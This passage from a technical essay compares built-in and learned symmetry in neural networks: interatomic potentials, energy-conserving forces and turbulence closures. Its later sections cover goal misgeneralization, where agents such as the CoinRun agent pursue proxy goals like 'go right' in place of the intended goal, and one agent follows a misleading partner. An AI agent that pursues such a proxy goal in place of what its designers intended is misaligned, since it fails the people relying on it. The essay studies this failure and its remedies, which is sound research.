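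But the scores in the table are for a symmetrized PET, whose outputs Bigi and colleagues averaged over a grid of rotations. Without the averaging, its structure error was 0.070, higher than either equivariant model's, while the other two scores barely changed. PET also needed more passes through the data to train, but each pass took less compute, which largely offset the extra passes.

Equivariant models have improved too. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained new versions of NequIP on the same three collections of crystals. The largest model had a heat conduction error of 0.129 and a structure error of 0.060, close to PET's, but used 32 million weights where PET used 730 million. It equalled eSEN's combined benchmark score and ran about ten times faster. Much of the work went into software, and compiling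 the network and rewriting its slowest operations made training five to ten times faster. A good part of the speed penalty for equivariance had therefore come from the code rather than the mathematics.

PET is also faster than eSEN, but Bigi and colleagues timed it on molecules, while Kavanagh and colleagues timed NequIP on silicon crystals, so these tests can't establish whether PET or NequIP is faster. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) compares them directly on a different problem, predicting how electrons are distributed in a molecule. PET took about a third of NequIP's time per atom and could fit 14 times as many atoms into a graphics processor's memory. It was also more accurate, but only after it was trained on a better-chosen version of the target, for which no NequIP model exists.

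They also found that built-in symmetry can hurt even when the symmetry holds exactly. Equivariant networks sort their features by angular order, which is 0 for a plain number, 1 for an arrow, and higher for patterns with more lobes. High orders take so much computation that designers usually leave them out and try to rebuild them by multiplying lower ones. This fails when the lower ones cancel. For example, if an atom has six identical neighbours, one on each side along each axis, the six arrows pointing to them add up to zero, and multiplying zeros cannot recover the missing information. The lowest order above 0 that does not cancel is 4.

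Atoms in a gold crystal have surroundings close to this. Abbott and colleagues trained MACE, an equivariant network, on the electronic structure of one slightly disturbed gold crystal and tested it on 99 others. When MACE had to rebuild the higher orders from products, it could fit the training crystal but often did no better on the others than predicting zero. With enough orders included, it generalized well. PET did well on almost every order without a cutoff, and a PET the same size as the complete MACE ran 1.7 times faster.

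Exact symmetry can also keep a simulation stuck in an unstable structure. At high temperatures, titanium atoms form a cubic arrangement that is unstable when the atoms are still. An exactly equivariant network must predict zero force on each atom in the perfect arrangement, so a calculation that starts there never leaves. The mirror-equivariant robot had to drive straight at a pillar for a similar reason, since it had no way to choose between left and right. PET's slight asymmetries push the atoms out of the cubic arrangement, and they settle into a stable structure. However, these asymmetries may also cause software to misidentify a crystal's symmetry. Of about 257,000 crystals that Bigi and colleagues relaxed with PET, 70 percent kept their original symmetry at a strict tolerance and 88 percent at a looser one.

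### Where learned symmetry stays weak

PET's equivariance error fell when Abbott and colleagues made the model larger and when they averaged several separately trained networks. Averaging $N$ networks shrinks the error by a factor of about $\sqrt N$, so eight networks cut it to a little over a third but need eight times the compute. For most properties, the remaining error had little practical effect.

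Electron density was the main exception. For its components of angular order 3 and 4, the equivariance error stayed at half or more of the rest of the error, regardless of network size. As the density predictions improved, their dependence on orientation made up a growing share of the remaining error. In the most accurate models, rotating a molecule changed its predicted dipole moment (the separation of positive and negative charge) by about half as much as the model's typical error. Learned symmetry is therefore good enough early in training, when other errors are larger, but may not be once the network has learned the rest of the task.

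Averages can also hide individual failures. Abbott and colleagues predicted Raman spectra, which are patterns in scattered light, for thousands of molecules. For one of them, 2,3,5,6-tetrafluoroaniline, the match to the correct spectrum ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending only on which way the molecule faced. Averaging the predictions over orientations did not bring the spectrum closer to the correct one. Across the whole test, badly predicted spectra depended on orientation more than ten times as strongly as well-predicted ones, and most of the failures involved kinds of molecule that were rare in training. The dependence on orientation seems to have been a symptom of how poorly the model had learned these molecules, not the cause of the errors.

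This makes the equivariance error a useful warning that a prediction may be wrong. Anyone can measure it by rotating the input, without knowing the right answer. A strictly equivariant network can't provide this warning, because its predictions are equally consistent under rotation for molecules it has learned well and molecules that were not in its training data.

### Rotations that never appear in training

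All these ordinary networks saw molecules turned in every direction. If training covers only some directions, built-in symmetry has a much larger advantage, and the reason takes one line to prove. Suppose the correct answer $y$ turns with the input $x$, and the network does too. Rotations preserve lengths, so the error on a rotated example is

$$\|f(gx) - gy\| = \|g f(x) - g y\| = \|f(x) - y\|.$$

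The error is therefore the same in every orientation, whichever orientations the network trained on.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* tests this with networks that predict how three-dimensional clouds of points will move. The training examples covered only 90 degrees of rotation about one axis. The equivariant network's error was the same in the worst unseen orientation as in the familiar ones. A larger ordinary network fitted the familiar orientations, but its error was 17.2 times as high in the worst unseen one. Augmenting the training data with all rotations reduced this factor to between 1.06 and 1.46 across the experiments.

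The equivariant network's squared error was the same in every orientation, but it was still about 43 percent of the error from predicting no movement. The network also had no advantage in the orientations that both networks were trained on. These were small experiments on a laptop, but the ratio of 1 follows from the proof and would hold at any size.

Augmentation removes most of a model's dependence on direction if it covers the whole rotation group. This is easy for molecules, since a program can rotate a list of coordinates by any angle, but harder for pictures from a tilted camera.

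### Flows that contain their own rotated copies

Some data naturally contains rotated examples. A turbulent fluid is full of eddies of different sizes that point in many directions, so even a single recording shows similar structures at many angles. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, call this implicit data augmentation. They trained networks to fill in the fine detail of a coarse picture of water or air flowing between two walls. Near a wall, the flow strongly favours certain directions. This preference is weaker in the middle of the channel but does not disappear.

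Without rotated copies in its training data, an ordinary network trained on the middle of the channel had an equivariance error of 0.0034, about a fifth of the 0.017 for one trained near the wall. The error fell as the number of recordings grew, and faster in the middle. Adding rotated copies reduced it further, especially near the wall, where the network had learned the least about the symmetry from the original data.

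They then compared these networks with an equivariant network, which had 246,000 weights, while the ordinary network had 1.79 million. The table gives the average error in thousandths of the flow's mean speed.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | Ordinary with rotated copies | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Later moments of the same flow | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Middle | A more turbulent flow | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
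| Middle | Near the wall | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Near the wall | Later moments of the same flow | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Near the wall | A more turbulent flow | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Near the wall | Middle | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The equivariant network did at least as well in every row with about a seventh of the weights, though it took about as long to train. Its advantage over the augmented network is between 0 and 0.2 in every row, and is no larger for unfamiliar flows than for familiar ones. The table therefore doesn't support McConkey and colleagues' claim that this advantage grows when the test flow differs from the training flow. For the more turbulent flow, which was the hardest test, symmetry made almost no difference, whether built in or learned from data.

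It is also debatable whether the symmetry holds exactly near a wall. The laws of fluid motion have no preferred direction, and McConkey and colleagues conclude that any network that relates one representation of a flow to another should have none either. But a coarse representation doesn't determine the fine detail, so the network has to estimate it, and the best estimate depends on which details are common. Near a wall, the common details differ along the wall and across it, so orientation could be informative, as it was for the aligned shapes in ModelNet40. The equivariant network still did slightly better there, so any harm from ignoring the wall's direction must have been smaller than the benefit of having less to learn.

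The benefit was clearer in a second task. Engineers often simulate a flow on a grid too coarse for the smallest eddies, and need a formula for the effect of the missing eddies. In *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), McConkey, Balla and colleagues trained networks to provide this formula. An equivariant network that received the flow in a small region matched the true effect best on every test with new flows, with about half as many weights as its ordinary counterpart. Symmetry helped most when the input had some spatial structure to rotate. Networks that received the flow at only a single point did no better than a formula from 1979, with or without the symmetry.

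High-quality simulations of turbulence take a lot of computation, so researchers often have only a few thousand snapshots of one flow. Datasets for interatomic potentials, by contrast, can contain over a hundred million structures, which is enough for a large ordinary network to learn the symmetry.

### Mirror twins

Reflections, like rotations, preserve every distance between atoms, but a reflection can turn a molecule into a different one. Many molecules, like hands, come in two mirror-image forms that no rotation can turn into each other. The two forms of carvone have the same atoms, bonds and distances, yet one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway.

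A network that receives only the distances between atoms cannot tell mirror-image molecules apart, however long it trains. It also needs a quantity that changes sign under reflection, such as the signed volume $a \cdot (b \times c)$ of the box formed by the arrows $a$, $b$ and $c$ from an atom to three of its neighbours. For the arrows $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the volume is 1. Reflecting the first axis turns the first arrow into $(-1,0,0)$ and the volume into −1, while every distance stays the same. Rotating the molecule doesn't change the volume, so a network can use it and still be exactly invariant to rotation.

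Whether invariance to reflection is a mistake depends on what the network predicts. An isolated molecule and its mirror image have the same energy, so the symmetry is correct for an interatomic potential. It is incorrect for smell and for the effects of many drugs, because the body's own molecules have a fixed handedness. Reflecting a drug and its receptor together would preserve their fit, but reflecting only the drug can change it. If both mirror images are equally common and only one of each pair works as a drug, a reflection-invariant network that predicts which ones work can be right only half the time, by the same bound as in the duck example.

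The mistake may not show up in training. If a dataset contains only one mirror-image form of each molecule, no label contradicts invariance to reflection, so the network can fit them all. Mouli and Ribeiro's rule would then accept the symmetry if reflections were on the list, and the network would give a drug's untested mirror image the same rating as the drug. Nowara and colleagues leave reflections out of the symmetries they want from a molecule generator because a reflection can alter a molecule's properties.

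Leaving reflection symmetry out of the architecture does little harm even when the symmetry holds. Kavanagh and colleagues simplified NequIP so that it is equivariant to rotations but no longer to reflections, which made it 1.5 to 2 times faster and changed its accuracy by less than 3 percent. An ordinary network can learn reflection symmetry from a single reflected copy of each structure, the least demanding entry in Bigi and colleagues' list.

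Learning to use handedness correctly is harder than learning to ignore it. Abbott and colleagues measured this on magnetic shielding, the weakening of a magnetic field by the electrons around an atomic nucleus, which chemists use to work out molecular structures. One part of the shielding changes differently from an ordinary arrow when reflected in a mirror. A network has to build this part from products of at least two arrows, much like the $b \times c$ in the signed volume. PET develops such features later in training than others, and they stay weaker. This part of the shielding is also the hardest for equivariant networks to learn. Giving each part of the shielding its own output stage reduced the equivariance error by 13 to 25 percent in the two larger versions of PET, but the handed features remained a minority even in the stage devoted to them.

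## Energy conservation in the forces on atoms

Most interatomic potentials predict an energy and compute the forces on atoms from its slope, which guarantees that the forces conserve energy. Some newer networks skip the energy and predict the forces directly, which is faster. The usual test for both is the average force error on structures held back from training. Direct-force networks sometimes do better on this test but still produce worse simulations. Test error is then a proxy for the intended objective, which is a simulation that behaves like the real material.

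### Forces as the slope of an energy

Let $V$ be the potential energy of a set of atoms and $r$ the list of all their coordinates. The forces are minus the gradient of the energy, so they push the atoms in the direction in which the energy falls fastest:

$$F = -\nabla V.$$

If the atoms move along any path that brings them back to where they started, $V$ returns to its old value, so the total work along the path is zero:

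$$\oint F \cdot dr = 0.$$

Physicists call such forces conservative. A network that outputs $V$ and differentiates it has conservative forces whatever values its weights take.

Energy conservation is usually explained by a symmetry in time. By Noether's theorem, a system's total energy stays constant if its behaviour derives from an energy function that doesn't change over time. A direct-force network predicts the same forces for the same positions at any moment, but those forces need not be the slope of any energy function.

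Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, checked 64 pretrained potentials against rules that the true forces obey exactly. In one check, they ran a simulation forward, reversed every velocity and ran it back. Direct-force models passed, because atoms retrace their paths under any force that depends only on their positions. Neither passing this check nor symmetry under rotation guarantees that a model conserves energy. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

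| Model | Forces | Rotation | Energy conservation | Time reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NequIP (large) | From an energy | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| PET (largest) | From an energy | 0.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| eSEN (small, direct) | Direct | 0.932 | 0.006 | 0.993 |

PET scores zero for rotation because the scale is very strict, and its learned symmetry is good enough for most purposes. But the table shows that a network can have either property without the other.

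### A force error of one percent

Suppose a spring pulls a unit mass toward the origin with a force equal to the mass's distance $r$ from the origin. If the mass circles the origin at radius 1, its speed is 1, and its kinetic and potential energies are each one half. Now suppose a direct-force network has learned this force but adds a counterclockwise force around the origin of size $0.01r$, so its force error is 1 percent everywhere.

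If the mass is moving counterclockwise, the swirl always pushes it forward. On each turn it gains about

$$2\pi \times 0.01 \approx 0.063,$$

or 6 percent of its energy. The circle widens, the swirl gets stronger with distance, and the energy doubles after about 11 turns. Rotation symmetry doesn't exclude this error, because a rotated swirl is the same swirl.

Another network might make the spring 5 percent too stiff. Its force error is five times as large, but its forces come from the energy $1.05\,r^2/2$, so the mass never spirals outward. It only completes its turns about 2.5 percent too quickly. A designer who compared only force errors would choose the swirling network.

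The two errors differ in direction. *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (Kang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows that only the part of a force error that points along the atoms' motion changes their true energy. In a simulated battery interface with 474 atoms, the researchers changed only the direction in which the atoms started to move. Starting in one direction gave an 11.6 percent larger maximum force error than starting in the other, but 36.1 percent less unwanted work. The measurement used a conservative model and covered only a quarter of a femtosecond (one femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so it supports the example's point about direction but not its point about long-term drift.

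### Water that heats itself

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, tested how much this matters in practice. They trained conservative and direct versions of two networks, PET and the older, less accurate SOAP-BPNN, on liquid water. They also tested ORB-v2, a general-purpose direct-force model that had not been trained on these data.

One set of simulations had no outside source of heat, so the temperature should have fluctuated without drifting. Another had a weak thermostat, which slightly adjusts the atoms' velocities to bring the temperature toward 300 kelvin. Force errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström.

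| Model | Forces | Force error | Without a thermostat | Average with a weak thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | From an energy | 19.4 | Stable | 300.3 K |
| PET | Direct | 24.8 | Heats steadily | 312.8 K |
| SOAP-BPNN | From an energy | 41.4 | Stable | 300.5 K |
| SOAP-BPNN | Direct | 111.9 | Heats extremely fast | 1.2 million K |
| ORB-v2 | Direct | Not comparable | Heats ten times faster than PET | 351.0 K |

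Direct PET heated by about 7 kelvin per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), enough to bring room-temperature water to its boiling point in about ten picoseconds. Direct PET is also less accurate than conservative PET, so comparing only those two can't show whether the heating came from the missing constraint or the lower accuracy. The conservative SOAP-BPNN had a much larger force error than direct PET, but its temperature stayed stable, so the heating came from the missing constraint.

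A stronger thermostat can hide the heating. When it acted on every atom separately, it brought direct PET's average temperature to within 0.1 kelvin of the target. But it also made molecules move through the liquid about five times more slowly, so a simulation would need to run much longer to explore the same range of arrangements. The extra running time would exceed the time saved by using direct forces.

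A gentler kind of thermostat adjusts only the total kinetic energy. With it, ORB's average temperature stayed within 1 kelvin of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 kelvin too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 kelvin too cold. These errors nearly cancelled in the average because water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen. With direct PET, hydrogen was 4 kelvin too cold and oxygen 10 kelvin too hot. In real water at equilibrium, both have the same temperature. The distances between molecules and the rate of diffusion were also wrong.

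Direct forces also caused problems in searches for stable structures, because an algorithm that follows non-conservative forces can keep circling without reaching one. Under a strict stopping rule, ORB finished 1 percent of its searches on small organic molecules, while two conservative models finished 92 and 94 percent. The gap was much smaller between the two versions of PET, which finished 52 and 58 percent of their searches on liquid water.

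The work done around a single loop doesn't reliably predict these failures. When Bigi and colleagues moved one water molecule around a closed path, ORB's forces did less net work than direct PET's (15 versus 132 thousandths of an electronvolt), yet the water heated up ten times faster with ORB.

### When the test score stops tracking the simulation

Direct-force models are only sometimes more accurate on the usual test. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, trained both versions of eSEN. The direct version had a slightly lower force error on crystals (43.6 against 44.0) but a much higher one on organic molecules (11.0 against 6.4). Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, suggest a plausible explanation for why direct models are sometimes more accurate,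 which is that they can fit the forces without having to keep them consistent with an energy.

The best-controlled comparison is in *MatCalc* (Liu, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which tested two versions of a newer ORB model that differ only in how they obtain forces.

| Measure | Direct | From an energy |
|---|---|---|
| Error in formation energy (thousandths of an electronvolt per atom) | 34 | 36 |
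| Error in heat capacity (joules per mole of atoms per kelvin) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Error in stiffness under compression (gigapascals) | 48 | 15 |
| Typical factor by which heat conduction is wrong | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| Energy drift in silicon (thousandths of an electronvolt per atom per picosecond) | 4.5 | Under 0.0001 |

The two versions also found equally good crystal structures. A designer who looked only at structures and formation energies would have no reason to accept the extra computation that the conservative version requires.

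In their 2026 work on PET, Bigi and colleagues also concluded that direct-force models with equal or better test errors often did worse on the tasks people use them for. The direct output of their largest model identified stable crystals about as accurately as the conservative output (97.6 against 97.7 percent), but its heat conduction error was higher (0.197 against 0.119). This comparison favours the conservative output, because the last stages of training gave the direct output little weight.

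Heat conduction is a demanding test because it depends on how the forces change when atoms move slightly. To calculate this change, a program shifts an atom by a small distance, subtracts the old force from the new one and divides by the distance. If the two force predictions are inconsistent by a fixed amount, a shift twenty times smaller makes the resulting error twenty times larger. Fu and colleagues found that an earlier ORB model's predictions of crystal vibrations got worse with smaller shifts. Its error in the highest frequency was 61 kelvin (a unit physicists also use for frequencies) with shifts of 0.2 ångströms and 309 kelvin with shifts of 0.01 ångströms. Conservative eSEN's error was 21 kelvin.

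Deriving forces from an energy doesn't by itself guarantee a stable simulation, because the energy also has to vary smoothly. To save time, some networks consider only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours, so the energy jumps when one neighbour replaces another. Adding such a limit to eSEN raised its force error on crystals only from 44.0 to 44.1, but its simulations no longer conserved energy.

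Fu and colleagues recommend checking whether a model conserves energy in a simulation before comparing test errors. Among the models that passed this check, a lower test error went with better predictions of heat conduction and vibrations, while the relation was weaker among the models that failed. Constraining a model to conserve energy thus makes its test error a better guide to whether it has learned the intended feature.

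Energy drift can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues tested another direct-force model, eqV2, that lost almost no energy over ten picoseconds in three crystals. Yet it had the largest error in predicting heat conduction of the five models they compared, with a typical prediction wrong by a factor of eight.

### Using direct forces without relying on them

Predicting forces directly is two to three times faster and uses less memory than differentiating an energy, which requires a second, backward pass through the network. *Orb-v3* (2025) releases both kinds of model and argues that the choice between them "may ultimately be workflow-dependent". Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that direct forces are good enough for some searches for stable structures, and Hänseroth and Dreßler consider them a reasonable choice for screening large numbers of materials.

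When Bigi and colleagues relaxed their crystals with PET's direct forces instead of its conservative ones, the share that kept their original symmetry fell from 70 to 16 percent at the strict tolerance, but only from 88 to 81 percent at the looser one. Software that classifies crystals by symmetry would need the looser tolerance.

A simulation can also use both kinds of force. In the 2025 water experiments, one network predicted direct forces at every step and corrected them with conservative forces at every eighth. The average temperature and the separate temperatures of hydrogen and oxygen were all correct. The simulation took about 20 percent longer than one with direct forces alone, whereas using conservative forces at every step took nearly twice as long. *The Convergence Frontier* (2026) describes a similar scheme in which a small direct-force network imitates a large one between corrections.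 It ran 15 to 30 percent faster than the same scheme with a small conservative network.

The other compromise is to use direct forces only for the first part of training. The network starts with separate outputs for energy and forces, and learns from both without the slow backward pass for forces. The designer then switches to forces calculated from the energy output and continues training. This second stage can be short because the network has already learned useful internal descriptions of the atoms.

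Fu and colleagues trained eSEN to predict forces directly for 60 passes through the data, then removed the direct-force output and trained it for 40 more passes with the energy-conservation constraint. Its final loss was lower than that of a network trained with the constraint for all 100 passes, and training took 40 percent less time. In the water experiments, the same method matched the accuracy of fully conservative training in about a third of the time. PET's large 2026 model was also trained with direct forces first.

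The finished network predicts exactly conservative forces, even though most of its training did not enforce the constraint. Unlike symmetrization after training, this method lets the weights adapt to the constraint before anyone uses the network.

### Why rotation is easier to learn

Ordinary networks learn rotation symmetry quickly from rotated copies of their training data, but no comparable copies exist for energy conservation. Whether the predicted forces conserve energy depends on how they change between neighbouring positions, and each training example gives the forces at only one position.

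If the mass on the spring moves slightly to the right, the swirl changes the upward force by 0.01 for each unit of distance. If the mass moves slightly upward, the swirl changes the rightward force by −0.01. These two numbers would have to be equal if the force were conservative, because both would come from the same second derivative of the energy. Bigi and colleagues therefore describe energy conservation as a symmetry of derivatives rather than of inputs.

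For 30 atoms with three coordinates each, the table of such responses has 90 rows and 90 columns, and its 8,010 off-diagonal entries must match in pairs. A designer could penalize mismatches during training, but calculating the whole table for every example takes too much computation. The designer also cannot repair the forces after training by averaging over transformed inputs, which works for rotation, because here there is no group of transformations to average over.

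Hänseroth and Dreßler evaluate trained models by checking the match along randomly chosen pairs of directions, which takes the same number of force predictions for any number of atoms. A training penalty based on the same idea might need little enough computation to be practical, but it would only make violations smaller.

Direct-force networks learn some of the constraint because their training data contain similar structures in slightly different positions. On Hänseroth and Dreßler's energy conservation scale, the direct version of ORB-v3 scored 0.21 and the conservative version scored 0.82. Direct versions of eSEN scored about 0.01.

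The reasons they don't learn more are partly conjecture. One suggestion is that training on forces puts too much emphasis on fast vibrations. In the water data, the forces within molecules are about four times as large as the forces on whole molecules, so they count about sixteen times as much in a squared error. Slow, collective movements of many molecules therefore have little influence on training, although they often matter most to chemists. Consistent with this, the mismatch in direct PET's responses was largest, relative to the responses themselves, between distant atoms. At around 6 ångströms, the two were about the same size. But this doesn't prove that the emphasis on fast vibrations caused the mismatch.

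Bigi and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as datasets and models grow, because the true forces are conservative and a perfect copy would be too. The spring example suggests this might help only slowly. A swirl ten times weaker would reduce the force error to 0.1 percent, but the energy would still double after about 110 turns, and simulations can run for millions of steps.

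## Agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent can earn full reward in training and then do the wrong thing, much as a force network can score well on its test and still ruin a simulation. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal that agreed with the intended goal in training. This can happen even if the designer specified the reward perfectly, because pursuing either goal earns the same reward as long as the two agree.

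### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. They trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, agents from all ten training runs still dodged enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

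The agent might have learned to go to the wall or to go right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the coin was visible. The same training had produced two different proxies for getting the coin, with the agent's behavior matching "go right" and the critic's estimates matching "go to the wall".

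Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese near the top right corner. Agents kept using the cheese's location as a proxy until the region where it could appear in training was quite large.

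In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Mirroring or rotating the level would not separate the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests, because it moves the keys and the chests together.

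### A flipped view and a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues describe two very different failures of one agent. The agent moves through a simulated world 32 metres on each side, with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It earns reward for visiting the spheres in the right order and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. The order changes between episodes. In training, an expert partner sometimes demonstrates the correct order, though it may disappear partway through the episode. The agent also observes the rewards it has received.

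In one test, the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. In another, they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this partner around the obstacles and kept losing reward, even though it could observe the losses. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, and it would have lost no reward if it had got stuck.

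No one has published a test of a flip-equivariant version of this agent, so its behaviour has to be inferred. Such a network would have to respond to a flipped view with flipped movements, so if it could find its way around a world, it could also find its way around the mirror image. A robot experiment in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* supports this. The researchers trained arms with objects in one fixed orientation and tested them with objects turned at random. The equivariant agent succeeded, and none of the ordinary ones did.

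In the sphere test, Shah and colleagues flipped only the agent's view. A flip-equivariant agent would move as if the world had flipped too, and might steer away from the spheres. The robot arm with randomly flipped camera images had the same problem. The designer would also have to flip the agent's movements back, and then the symmetry should prevent the first failure.

It would do nothing about the second. In a mirrored world, the partner's path is mirrored along with the spheres, so a flip-equivariant network can learn either to follow the partner or to visit the spheres in the rewarded order. The symmetry could make things worse, because an agent that gets stuck in a mirrored world is harmless, while an equivariant one would follow a misleading partner there as skilfully as anywhere else.

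Making the agent invariant to the partner's route would stop it from following the partner, but would also discard the information that makes an expert partner useful. The agent should follow its partner until the rewards show that the partner is wrong. Training with a wider range of partners, which Shah and colleagues mention as a possible remedy, could teach it to do this.

### A coin and a lamp

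Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor and has to reach a coin. In training, the coin and a lamp are always at the right end. The table shows what the agent would do under each of three rules in the four possible arrangements of coin and lamp.

| Coin | Lamp | Always go right | Go to the lamp | Go to the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Left | Left | Right | Left | Left |
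| Right | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| Left | Right | Right | Right | Left |

The agent can go left or right in each arrangement, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. Training covers only the first row, where eight of the rules give the correct direction.

Left-right equivariance requires the agent to reverse its direction when the corridor is mirrored. Mirroring swaps the first row with the second and the third with the fourth, so the agent must go in opposite directions within each pair. Of the eight rules, only going to the lamp and going to the coin satisfy this. The equivariance is extrinsic in training because mirrored corridors never occur there, but it still excludes always going right.

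Mirror symmetry can't separate the lamp from the coin, because both move when the corridor is mirrored. The agent therefore learns to pursue whichever is easier to learn, as in the two-feature example. If the lamp gives a much stronger signal, the agent will probably walk to the lamp when the two are at opposite ends.

Invariance to moving only the lamp does separate them. It requires the same action in the first and third rows, and in the second and fourth. This leaves two rules that fit the training data: always going right and going to the coin. Adding left-right equivariance leaves only going to the coin.

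To impose this invariance, the designer must already know that the lamp is a proxy and be able to find it in the agent's input. The lamp is easy to find and move if the input is a list of objects and their positions. If the input is a camera image, a program has to erase the lamp, paint it in at the other end and correct the light on the walls. If there is also a potted plant at the right end that the designer overlooked, the agent can learn to go to the plant instead.

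A designer can move the coin in some training episodes without knowing which proxy the agent might learn. Moving it breaks its connection with the lamp, the plant and the right-hand end at once, which is probably why placing the coin randomly in so few episodes helped so much in CoinRun. A designer who can move the goal freely therefore has little need for a symmetry. The symmetry would be more useful when the designer can alter the proxy but not the goal. For example, someone training a hospital robot can't rearrange the patients, but can easily use a program to recolour the walls in the robot's camera images.

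### What makes one goal easier to learn

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 post, guesses that agents tend to learn whichever successful goal takes the fewest parameters to specify. In a network with only three weights, for example, the networks that pursue a goal form a surface if the goal fixes one weight and a line if it fixes two. Training should be more likely to reach the surface than the line. The post asks whether designers could make the intended goal the simplest one, and building in a symmetry is one way to try. A commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than the simplicity of the result.

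There is some evidence that the order of training affects which goals agents learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, 96 of them on two goals in succession. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, calculated from some of the pairs, predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90 percent of the others. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

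These results suggest that correcting the data late in training may leave an early proxy partly in place. A built-in symmetry would apply from the first step, but Brown and Young did not vary the architecture, so their experiments can't test whether that would help.

They also found that shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Both groups used convolutional networks, so the general type of architecture isn't enough to predict which feature an agent will prefer.

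An agent can also have more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. The network represented these goals redundantly in many places, which would make either one difficult to remove after training.

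As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether a built-in symmetry prevents goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues suggested trying a different inductive bias (a built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others), and Shah and colleagues hoped that understanding these biases better would let designers favour the intended goal. But the remedies researchers have tested mostly change the training data. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, focuses on choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. Levels with the cheese elsewhere are especially useful for correcting an agent that always runs to one corner, because it does badly on them.

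The CoinRun agents had one partial symmetry, since their convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts. This didn't prevent them from learning the wrong goal, because always going right is compatible with that symmetry. The cheese maze would make a better test. A network equivariant to quarter turns has to treat the four corners alike, so it can't learn to prefer the top right one unless something in the picture marks it. The designer would have to vary the agent's starting point, since a fixed start could mark the corner. Even then, the agent might learn to look for cheese only in corners, because turning the maze only moves the cheese from one corner to another.

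### Moral consistency as a symmetry

A more ambitious idea is to apply equivariance to moral and legal judgments, with a swap of names in place of a rotation. If a language model is given a story in which Maria stole a bicycle from Tom, swapping their names in the story should swap them in the model's judgment and change nothing else.

Supporters hope that such a model would need much less human feedback, because a correction in one case would cover every equivalent case. They also hope to combine several principles in one network, as designers combine rotations and shifts. But they don't yet have a method for building in a moral principle. A program can rotate an image without identifying what is in it, but deciding which details of a theft are irrelevant is itself a moral judgment. Even a name can matter if it identifies the owner of the bicycle.

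*Moral gauge theory*, a post that describes itself as speculative, takes its mathematics from physics instead. In quantum mechanics, multiplying a particle's wave function $\phi$ by $e^{i\alpha}$ changes the function but not the measurable probabilities, because

$$|e^{i\alpha}\phi|^2 = |\phi|^2.$$

Physicists call such a change of description a gauge transformation. The post treats switching between moral frameworks as the same kind of change and proposes looking for a reward that stays the same under it. Current methods average over people's conflicting judgments, and the post argues that an average has no particular reason to hold up in situations unlike the training data, while a reward with the right invariance might.

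The post also raises objections to its own proposal. It doesn't specify the group of transformations, and it acknowledges that nobody can check a moral symmetry against measurements the way physicists check theirs. It tentatively suggests implementing the idea by penalizing judgments that break the invariance. The post accepts that there may be no useful invariant reward if moral frameworks disagree too deeply, but argues that a reward without a robust invariant would not generalize anyway.

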